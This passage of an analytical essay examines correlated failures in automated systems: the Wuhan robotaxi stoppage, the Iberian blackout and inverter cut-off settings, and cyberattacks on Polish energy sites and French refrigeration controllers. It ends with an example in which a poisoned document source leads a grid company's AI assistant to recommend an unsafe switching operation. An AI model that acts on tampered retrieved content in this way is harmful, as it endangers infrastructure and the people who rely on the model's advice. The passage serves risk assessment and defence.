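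Neither result converts into a β. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a fleet operator needs to know how often both are wrong, even if their errors differ. If one robot swerves at a puddle and another freezes there, both have failed.

Evidence on robot-control models is thinner. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on simulated tasks for a robot arm. Modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm, cut success from 95% to below 30%. Several models were fragile to the same changes, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument would lead one to expect. But success rates for each model don't show whether two models fail on the same trials. The models had also trained on the same set of tasks, so their common weakness may come more from that training than from anything general to robots.

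Finding out whether two machines share parts is easier than finding out whether they make the same errors. OpenVLA, an open robot-control model from a mostly academic team, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, both process camera images with SigLIP, a vision network published by Google. Using both models would protect a warehouse against one supplier's bankruptcy or bad update, but perhaps much less against a scene that SigLIP represents badly.

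For physical machines, the number that fail at once depends on timing as much as on the shared weakness. Knight and Leveson gave all 27 programs the same input, but a thousand delivery robots on different pavements meet different conditions. If their model misreads puddles, the failures will be scattered and look independent in the records until it rains across the whole city. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 had that effect. It put out the traffic lights, and a Waymo fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars ended up blocking roads, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Each car had presumably faced dark junctions before, but the whole fleet had not faced them in one evening.

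Physical machines also stay stopped after they fail, so failures accumulate. A program that gets one input wrong can get the next one right a millisecond later, but a halted car may wait an hour for somebody to fetch it. Multiplying individual failure probabilities works tolerably well for wear, because brakes and motors mostly fail independently unless they came from the same bad batch.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

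Wuhan has been the main testing ground in China for Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars began to stop in the middle of the city's main roads and elevated highways. The traffic police hotline received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). *The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that some cars halted in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides.

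The number of robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan is less certain than headlines suggested. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video, while the official police statement gave no number. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article written 100 days later, gives 80 to 100. Estimates of the fleet's size vary more. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* says about 1,000 Apollo Go cars worked in Wuhan, while *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 星岛头条, says about 400. The fault therefore stopped between about a tenth and a quarter of the fleet, or a larger share of the cars on the road at the time.

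CarExpert puts the length of the outage at around two hours, which fits the passengers' accounts. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a man named Lu was on the Third Ring Road when his car stopped, and that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that his car moved itself off the carriageway at about 10 p.m., but he did not dare get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived an hour later. Another passenger told Bloomberg that he needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which asked him to stay in the car (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026). One rider, however, pressed the emergency button, spoke to an agent within seconds and walked away.

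In their statement early on 1 April, the police said that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure, that all passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt. But the stationary cars caused crashes. Videos showed some being hit from behind, and CarExpert mentions at least three accidents.

"System failure" explains almost nothing, and others tried to fill the gap:

- Apollo Go's own messages to passengers blamed the network. An automated voice in Lu's car spoke of a "network issue", and customer service gave the same reason.
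- Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that communication between the cars and the company's servers had more likely broken down than the driving software.
- Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) left both possibilities open, a fault in cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms.
- Unnamed industry insiders said that the cars had run a safety self-check and stopped on purpose.

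The 100-days article in 凤凰网 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered the stop, but names no source. Most of these accounts are compatible, since a lost connection could have triggered a deliberate stop. A lost connection is the best-supported explanation, because Apollo Go's messages, the professor's reasoning and the way the cars stopped all point to it. One passenger's car warned her of a problem for more than ten minutes before it stopped, which also looks more like a failing connection than a sudden crash of the driving software. None of this explains why the connection failed, since a server fault, a bad update, a telecoms problem and an intrusion would all look much the same to a passenger.

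No official cause appears to have been published. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the findings would be made public. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. But the company had updated the risk notice customers accept when booking, which now lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power cuts. At the end of November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) described the service's status without giving a cause.

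Most of the downtime came after the two-hour stoppage. Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April, and 凤凰网 reported on 3 August that customers could hail cars again in three districts (*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). China also froze new robotaxi licences for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A hundred cars stopped for two hours is 200 car-hours, while a whole fleet idle for four months is between 1.2 million and 3 million car-hours, depending on which fleet size is right. Even in late November, according to 虎嗅网, the authorities were describing road tests in one district ahead of a phased return to commercial service. An estimate that counted only the technical fault would have missed more than 99.9% of the downtime, so an operator's table of causes needs a row for the suspension that may follow a public failure.

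The published record from Wuhan also contains too few events to give a precise failure rate. FintecDaily lists two earlier episodes there: several cars stalled in the street in July 2024, and a map fault led the company to suspend service that August. That makes three events in the roughly 3.6 years since Apollo Go began fully driverless commercial rides in the city in August 2022, or about one every 14 months. The 95% range runs from one every six years to more than two a year. Even this range assumes that the July 2024 cars stopped for a shared reason and that no smaller stoppage went unreported.

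## Checking automatic settings that act in unison on the power grid

So few stoppages are on record in Wuhan that nobody outside Baidu can say how often its cars might stop again. Electricity grids are easier to check in advance because much of their equipment disconnects at a fixed voltage or frequency. An engineer can collect these settings and add up how much equipment would disconnect at each one. The danger comes from devices that share a setting, because together they can take away more power than the grid can replace, even when each one protects itself exactly as its maker intended.

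### Inverters and their limits

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, but the grid carries alternating current. An electronic device called an inverter converts one into the other, and most new wind turbines use one too. It continuously measures the grid's frequency and voltage and disconnects if either leaves a set range. Disconnecting protects the inverter's circuits and keeps a solar roof from feeding a line that a repair crew believes is dead.

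Frequency is the number of cycles the current completes each second, 50 in Europe. It is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it rises when power stations produce more than customers use. Voltage varies from place to place. On high-voltage lines it depends mostly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering any energy and is measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage. A long line that carries little power supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to be high on a lightly loaded grid.

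An inverter at a fixed power factor absorbs reactive power in constant proportion to the power it delivers, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, it absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW. An inverter in voltage control instead absorbs more when the voltage rises and less when it falls. If a cloud or a price change halves the output of a solar farm at a fixed power factor, the farm also absorbs half as much reactive power, so the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

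### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official findings. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's electricity grid operators. Experts from Austria and Hungary led its 49-member panel, although ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that Spain's grid operator and regulator also had members on it.

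The trouble began with oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the fullest account, reports that unstable converters in southern Spain forced a swing of 0.63 cycles a second from 12:03 to 12:08. From 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the continental grid swung against each other at about 0.2 cycles a second. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. But with more lines each carrying less power, the grid produced more reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the swings.

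By 12:32, 84 seconds before the grid collapsed, the swings had died down and the voltage on the main network was below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants at fixed power factor cut their output by about 500 MW, and so absorbed less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar |
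| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of solar |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the system collapsed |

At Granada, the protection acted on the 220 kV side of the transformer while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, inside the normal range, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* how this can happen. Operators or automatic gear can adjust a transformer's ratio in steps, but automatic gear typically waits 30 to 120 seconds before each step. If the grid's voltage climbs quickly while the ratio is still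 set for an earlier, lower voltage, the voltage on the plant's side gets too high.

The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants, whose protection then tripped them too, and each trip removed more absorption. This was a cascade in the sense used for the port's tractors, and it was fast because many plants had little margin. The three groups of trips disconnected about 2,000 MW of generation, or 8% of Spanish demand, which Digital Substation gives as 25,638 MW.

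Both countries had automatic schemes that cut off some customers when the frequency falls. The schemes worked as designed but didn't help, because engineers had built them for a shortage of power rather than an excess of voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest manually.

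Restoration took much longer than the collapse. Operators brought in power from France and Morocco while other teams tried to start plants that need no outside supply. Several of these local restarts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephones also failed at distribution companies and power stations. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission network at about 4 a.m. In October 2026, Spain's regulator warned that nobody had ever tested the full restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

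### What the panel found

The panel named no single cause. It described several weaknesses, none of which would have brought the system down alone.

One problem was the narrow gap between the voltages allowed in operation and those at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was therefore 5 kV or zero. In Portugal the operating limit was 420 kV.

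Many plants didn't keep even to those numbers. Some had cut-offs below the legal minimum, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a spike pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. After some plants disconnected too early, the rest reached limits at which they were allowed to disconnect.

Several conventional power stations also fell short on the morning of 28 April. Spain's rules required large ones to adjust their reactive power to the voltage and counted the service as delivered if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour matched the target. These stations matched it less often. The panel didn't decide whether they had broken the rule, which set no response speed and no penalty for missing the target.

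Rooftop solar is the least certain part of the account. Data from two inverter makers show a correlation between the voltage rise and the loss of small solar systems, but distribution companies couldn't see what those systems were producing. Some larger plants had no records. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it couldn't find the cause of some early trips because fault records were missing.

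The panel's main recommendations follow from these weaknesses:

- Generators should use voltage control wherever possible, and grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, as its neighbours do.
- Grid operators should check the protection settings of generators and investigate every unexpected trip, even on an ordinary day.
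- Small solar systems should stay connected through short periods of high voltage.
- Emergency plans should respond to fast voltage changes as well as to falling frequency.

None of this binds anyone. The panel describes its recommendations as voluntary, and following them up is outside its mandate.

### How much blame renewables carry

The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Euronews, 2026). Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, disagreed, saying the problem was how the grid controls its voltage, whichever plants produce the power (Science Media Centre Spain, *Final blackout report by European operators*).

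He is right about the technology. Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control without using that capability, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. Plants at a fixed power factor were following the rules. El Español's *La CNMC apura los expedientes del apagón* (2026) reports that Spain had approved 2.2 GW of solar for voltage control by December 2025, and that industry sources said most of the country's solar fleet, including every plant built after 2019, already had the equipment. But the plants in the three big groups of trips were all wind and solar, and some of them had illegally low settings. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) cites a study by Bialek that criticises both the early trips and the fixed power factor, and compares Spain's approach unfavourably with those of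 Britain, Ireland and Portugal.

Spain's large utilities blame the blackout on Red Eléctrica, the grid operator. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), their association says that Red Eléctrica ran the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, meaning the large spinning machines in gas, nuclear and hydro plants. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) supports part of this charge. It notes that the number of voltage-controlling units on the schedule was the lowest of 2025, and that a generator had become unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it. Two of the utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, so its emphasis deserves some caution.

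Red Eléctrica answers that it asked for a new voltage-control rule in 2020 and that the regulator, the CNMC, approved one only after the blackout, as La Opinión de Málaga's *Red Eléctrica acusa a Competencia de "falta de precisión"* (2026) reports. The CNMC's president told parliament that the existing rules were sufficient. The government agrees, and its energy secretary blamed the delay on companies with an interest in blocking the new rule, according to Diario de Ibiza's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026).

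In the panel's simulations, more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, which supports the utilities' view that more voltage-controlling plants should have been running. The simulations also showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. Solar plants could also have provided the missing reactive power if Spain had asked them to.

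Running the grid more cautiously since then cost an extra €666 million up to March 2026, according to a Red Eléctrica figure reported in Diario Córdoba's *La CNMC se blinda frente a reclamaciones por el apagón* (2026). The legal question remains open. The CNMC had 66 cases under way by May 2026, and by 3 December it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

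A smaller blackout in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian one, involved the same kind of protection. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the grid was running above 420 kV when every transformer between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped together.

### Two earlier warnings

Germany had faced a similar problem with frequency more than a decade earlier. Its connection rules told small generators on low-voltage lines to disconnect at once if the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. This did no harm while solar was scarce, but by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25 GW of solar panels, most of them on low-voltage lines. On a sunny day, a rise of 0.2 Hz could have disconnected several times as much generation as the 3 GW of fast reserve that continental Europe shares could replace. A larger rise had already happened in November 2006, when the European grid split into three and the frequency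 in the north-eastern part went above 51 Hz. This is a clearer example than Spain of correctly working devices creating a danger together, because no inverter was faulty and no owner had broken a rule.

In July 2012, the German government ordered a refit of about 315,000 solar installations. Technicians either spread the older inverters' cut-off frequencies between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz or reset the inverters to reduce their output gradually. New inverters had to reduce output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2. ENTSO-E's *System Operations Reports* lists a May 2012 study of solar cut-off settings in several other countries. A 2016 EU connection code made gradual reduction standard, but it lets grid operators allow the smallest generators to disconnect at randomised frequencies instead.

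On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire near San Bernardino, California, caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared one of them within a few hundredths of a second, as it should, but about 1,200 MW of solar power went offline. A 2017 investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, found that about 700 MW was lost because inverters calculated the frequency from a briefly distorted wave and got a value below 57 Hz. The true frequency had barely moved from 60 Hz. Most of the rest was lost because inverters paused when the voltage was outside their range.

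The grid withstood the loss, and the remedy for the false reading was to make inverters wait briefly before acting on such readings. But in October 2017 another California fire, Canyon 2, caused a loss of about 900 MW, this time mainly because of voltage settings. NERC issued guidance for years before federal regulators approved a standard in 2025 that requires large inverter-based plants to ride through such disturbances.

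Both repairs first addressed the threshold that had caused the scare and left others in place. Europe's code spread out the frequencies at which small generators disconnect, but in 2026 the panel still had to recommend that small solar systems stay connected during high voltage. After the Iberian grid briefly separated from the rest of Europe in July 2021, an earlier panel had asked more generally that regulators, grid operators and owners of small generators make sure units met the security rules, according to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

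### Adding up the thresholds

An operator can check for this weakness in four steps:

1. Collect the setting in force on each device, with its time delay and the point where it measures. A copy of the rules won't do, because so many Spanish settings differed from them.
2. Add up how much power would leave at each threshold, at the hour when those devices produce the most.
3. Compare each sum with the reserve that can respond in time.
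4. Where the sum is larger, spread the thresholds out, move them further from normal, or replace the cut-off with a gradual response.

Suppose an island grid uses 10,000 MW at noon and gets 4,000 MW of it from solar. Its other power stations can add 600 MW within seconds. The engineer finds that 1,800 MW of the solar is set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, and plans to spread those inverters across eleven new cut-off frequencies, with about 164 MW at each.

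| Cut-off | Leaves now | Leaves after the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 1,800 MW | None |
| 50.3 and 50.4 Hz | None | 164 MW at each |
| 50.5 Hz | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 50.6 to 50.9 Hz | None | 164 MW at each 0.1 Hz |
| 51.0 Hz | 300 MW | 464 MW |
| 51.1 to 51.4 Hz | None | 164 MW at each 0.1 Hz |
| 51.5 Hz | 1,400 MW | 1,400 MW |

Suppose the island's export cable fails while it is carrying 700 MW. The surplus power pushes the frequency past 50.2 Hz before the other stations can reduce their output. With the old settings, 1,800 MW of solar then disconnects, and the 700 MW surplus becomes a 1,100 MW shortage. The reserve covers 600 MW, and the island has to cut off customers to make up the other 500 MW.

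After the refit, the first two steps remove 327 MW and leave a surplus of 373 MW. If the frequency still reaches 50.5 Hz, another 500 MW disconnects, causing a shortage of 127 MW, which the reserve covers easily. The engineer set no new inverters to disconnect at 50.5 Hz because that would have raised the total there to 664 MW, more than the reserve. The 1,400 MW set to disconnect at 51.5 Hz also exceeds the reserve, but the frequency reaches that level only if the surplus is larger than the 2,600 MW that would already have disconnected.

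Missing settings can still make the island fail the check. Suppose it has another 700 MW of rooftop panels whose settings nobody knows. Alalem Albustami and Taha assume the worst case for such plants and refuse to certify them as safe. Under that assumption, all 700 MW would cut off at 50.5 Hz, and the loss at that frequency would be 1,200 MW. The island can't pass until someone confirms that at least 600 MW of those panels have harmless settings.

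Voltage takes more work, because it is local and each trip changes it. Alalem Albustami and Taha compare the rise that a trip causes at another plant with the margin that plant has left. In simplified form, the ratio is

K = S × Q / h,

where Q is the reactive absorption lost, S is how far the voltage at the other plant rises for each MVAr lost, and h is the gap between its present voltage and its cut-off. If K reaches 1, the other plant trips too.

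On one stretch of the island's network the voltage is 434 kV, and each 100 MVAr of lost absorption adds 2 kV. Solar farm A absorbs 150 MVAr and trips at 435 kV, B absorbs 100 and trips at 437, C absorbs 120 and trips at 439, and D trips at 445. A small disturbance adds 1 kV and trips A, which adds another 3 kV. B was 2 kV below its cut-off when A tripped, so the ratio of rise to margin is 1.5 and B trips too. C had a margin of 4 kV and would have survived the loss of A alone, with a ratio of 0.75, but losing B brings the total rise to 5 kV and C trips. The voltage ends at 442.4 kV, and D stays connected. No farm would have tripped if A's cut-off had been 440 kV, or if one farm in voltage control had quickly absorbed an extra 50 MVAr.

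Alalem Albustami and Taha's full method also includes delays and the response of other controls. In simulations, including one on an artificial 2,000-node grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off further trips within the time that protection takes to act. Operators have poorer data than a simulation does, as the panel's missing records show.

Large consumers belong in the calculations too. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) notes that data centres also disconnect when the voltage leaves a set band, and losing a large load pushes the frequency up. The same table gives a first idea of what an intruder could do by deliberately switching off many inverters.

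Engineers can widen cut-off limits only as far as the hardware allows, because high voltage destroys equipment. Spreading cut-offs across different frequencies is also a little unfair, since an owner whose cut-off is 50.3 Hz loses sales more often than one whose cut-off is 51.4 Hz.

### Simple controls and smarter ones

None of these failures involved AI, and most of the equipment only followed fixed settings. The inverters in the Blue Cut Fire also had to calculate the frequency, and they shared a weakness in that calculation as well as in the threshold. A list of cut-offs alone would not have revealed the weakness in the calculation.

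Devices that learn their behaviour can also act in unison. Suppose one company's software runs 2,000 MW of home batteries on the island and decides, from prices and weather, when to charge them and when to sell. If every battery runs the same model on the same data, they may all start selling in the same second, at a price that no table of settings lists. Simpler equipment already acts together on a schedule. According to EPRI's review, changes in market schedules at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations in Spain.

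For such devices, the operator has to replace the first step of the check with a test. It can feed each version of the software the same recorded events, such as the voltage in southern Spain on 28 April, and log how much power leaves or changes direction, and when. The rest of the check stays the same, but the result covers only the tested events, while a list of simple cut-offs covers any frequency the grid might reach.

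A simple limit outside the learned software gives firmer protection. If a separate controller limits each battery's change in output to 10% of its capacity a minute, the fleet can't shift by more than 200 MW in a minute, whatever commands the model sends. The island's 600 MW of reserve can cover that change for three minutes, long enough for an operator to notice. The limit has to run on separate code, though, or one bad update could remove it from every battery at once.

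## Assessing what one intrusion could reach

A careless programmer, or an intruder who has taken over the company's update channel, could send out an update that removes the safety limit from 2,000 MW of home batteries. Past faults are little help in estimating how often such intrusions will happen. But a defender can ask how many machines an intruder could command or disable through one account, supplier service or update channel, and how much of the service those machines provide.

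Each of these routes is an access path, and all the points through which an intruder could reach a system make up its attack surface. A larger attack surface isn't always worse. A thousand solar roofs, each with its own password, have more points of entry than one maintenance account that can access them all, but each password gives an intruder access to only one roof.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

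Wind and solar farms feed the grid through substations that usually have no staff on site. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, intruders damaged equipment at the substations of at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, the national response team CERT Polska attributes all the attacks to a single group and concludes that their aim was purely destructive.

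The farms all protected their networks with the same make of device, and its login was open to the internet and secured only by a password. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have opened many of the farms. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that this happened, because the intruders had erased the devices' records. Inside the substations, much of the equipment still had its factory password.

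The intruders disabled the controllers through which grid operators monitor and command each farm, along with the converters that carry those signals. At some sites they also wiped the local control computer, and in two cases they disabled protective relays. Some control computers survived because they had a different password.

The damage cut the farms' communications, so grid operators could no longer control the sites, but the turbines and panels were unaffected and kept generating power. CERT Polska warns that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well, though its analysis found that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At the large heating plant, where intruders had been active for months, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data, and the heat supply continued.

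In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported an intrusion at a second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The intruders stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. At about 7:30 a.m., staff began resetting the controllers and reloading them from backups, and they kept customers supplied. The intruders remained in the network until after 10 a.m. The reset erased records that investigators later needed.

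Contractors were working at the plant that morning, so its managers first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. Its investigators took more than three months to find the attackers' route, which began at a wind farm. The farm and the heating plant both had equipment on a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with remote sites, and the network's settings let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska found that such settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread elsewhere.

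The heating plant could have listed all its own logins without noticing that a wind farm's password could be used to reach the plant's turbine. An access path must therefore include everything that can be reached from the first machine, even equipment that belongs to someone else.

It is less clear who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in it largely match those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had never been publicly linked to a destructive attack. The data-wiping software somewhat resembles the tools of another group, Sandworm, which has a long record of sabotage in Ukraine. The security company ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm in January 2026 with medium confidence, but CERT Polska considers the resemblance too weak to settle the matter. American prosecutors have tied the two groups to different Russian intelligence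 services. Which group was responsible matters for sanctions and for predicting further attacks, but the shared passwords would have been available to either.

### About 700 French shops

A refrigeration controller reads the temperature in a cabinet and starts cooling or defrosting as needed. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders changed the defrost settings at about 700 French food businesses so that the equipment heated the food. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's account, records heavy losses of stock and at least 15 fires. Most of the victims were supermarkets, but they included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. The government also links the campaign to moderate damage at several small hydroelectric plants.

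The shops belonged to rival chains with no single operator, but they had equipment in common. Interaksyon's *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026), a Reuters report, names the software of the Danish firm Danfoss and of Copeland, which also owns the Dixell brand. Danfoss said many of the affected units were out of date or too old to receive updates. Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss interfaces visible on the internet on 13 October but couldn't tell how many were vulnerable.

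Dominique Schelcher, who runs the chain Coopérative U, wrote on X that connecting these controllers to the internet lets shops monitor temperatures around the clock and respond quickly to faults, according to Information Age's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia*. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), an NPR report, notes that equipment suppliers' contracts can require remote access for maintenance, so some owners may have had little choice about connecting them.

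About 7% of France's 10,000 supermarkets lost refrigeration in a cyberattack, and the finance minister said the country's food supply was not at risk (Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*). The share could be much higher or lower for a single chain. The attack affected 80 of Coopérative U's 2,000 stores, or 4%.

A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe. It also reached France's blood service through a company that supplies refrigeration equipment to three of its sites. Alarms there warned staff, who responded in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*.

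On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR cites four pieces of evidence. The attackers used the same infrastructure to scout other industrial equipment with methods the unit is known to use, and they used a scanning tool it favours. A propaganda site associated with the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi. Iran's foreign ministry rejected the "baseless and malicious allegations" the next day.

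The overlap in infrastructure and methods is the most persuasive of the four. Anybody can leave traces of a language, and a propaganda site may publicise an attack that its owners had nothing to do with. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion. Before the accusation, Ken Munro of the British security firm Pen Test Partners had told Reuters that the weaknesses were so well known that the culprits could have been "kids messing around". Shop owners would be wise to plan for that possibility too, since equipment that an amateur could sabotage needs fixing whether or not Iran was responsible.

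### Suppliers with standing access

Suppliers often already have the kind of access that the French intruders had to find, because makers of connected machines commonly keep remote access after the sale to update software and diagnose faults. The fear is that a maker could misuse this access, that a government could order the maker to misuse it, or that an intruder could gain it by taking over the maker's service.

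Solar inverters are the best-studied case. China had about 80% of the world's capacity for making solar and battery inverters in 2025, according to *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary from the International Energy Agency. In Antena 3's *China ar putea controla rețeaua electrică europeană*, Christoph Podewils of a European solar manufacturers' association argues that anyone who buys a Chinese inverter has to trust both its maker and the Chinese government, which could give the maker orders. He concludes that China could indirectly control hundreds of gigawatts in Europe. His association's members compete with the Chinese makers, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize this risk.

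The strongest evidence on scale comes from a solar industry report, SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), in which the consultancy DNV used simulations to estimate that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of solar could significantly affect Europe's grid. More than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers each control far more than 3 GW. Continental Europe's shared fast reserve is also 3 GW, so an intruder in any one of those companies' systems could, in principle, switch off more power than the reserve can replace.

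DNV's result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumed that anyone with remote access to a solar site could start and stop it, change its settings and replace its software. DNV based this on weak access controls it had seen at real sites, but the assumption won't hold everywhere. DNV also found no significant attack on solar infrastructure up to April 2025. The Polish attack came eight months later and hit substations but not the inverters.

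Standing access is a concern with other machines too. Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, reported in 2025 that the Chinese maker of one electric bus could reach its control systems for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory stop it. In 2024 a US congressional inquiry found that some Chinese-built port cranes had mobile modems not listed in the purchase contracts. In 2025 security researchers found an undocumented remote-access service on the Unitree Go1, a Chinese robot dog. None of these investigations found that a maker had disabled a customer's machines.

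Equipment makers, including Western ones, have remote access for maintenance, so that access alone does not prove hostile intent. An owner who cut it off would lose remote fault diagnosis and quick security fixes, and would probably pay for more site visits. The IEA reports that China's commerce ministry objected strongly when the EU stopped funding solar, wind and storage projects that use inverters from countries it considers high-risk. An undocumented modem is harder to excuse than a documented update service, but it may still be the result of carelessness.

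A criminal who breaks into an honest company's update service reaches as many inverters as a hostile company would, so the danger doesn't depend on the company's intent. DNV treats the two cases separately, and a ban on certain countries' products mostly addresses the threat from hostile companies.

The EU's funding restrictions would leave a lot of equipment in place, because the IEA expects them to apply directly only to large projects that receive EU money, which excludes most rooftop systems. The European Commission has refused to postpone the phase-out of Chinese inverters (Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026)), and an expert group has asked it to go further and restrict high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026)). Lithuania instead restricts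 the remote control of inverters, and since May 2026 its rules have covered existing installations as well as new ones. China doesn't allow remote control of devices on its power grid, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

### When operators share an AI supplier

An operator that uses an AI model also depends on the model's suppliers. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) review how the most capable general-purpose AI changes the security of infrastructure. They define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run such a system, including the training data, the model, the documents it consults, the cloud service that runs it and the channel that updates it. They warn that a compromise anywhere in this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. For example, two ports with different owners,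 networks and passwords could both be running a model that somebody altered before either bought it.

In one example, a grid company uses an AI assistant to help staff diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document source the assistant consults, without ever logging in to the grid's control system. The assistant then recommends a switching operation that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and the operator on duty, who is tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation.

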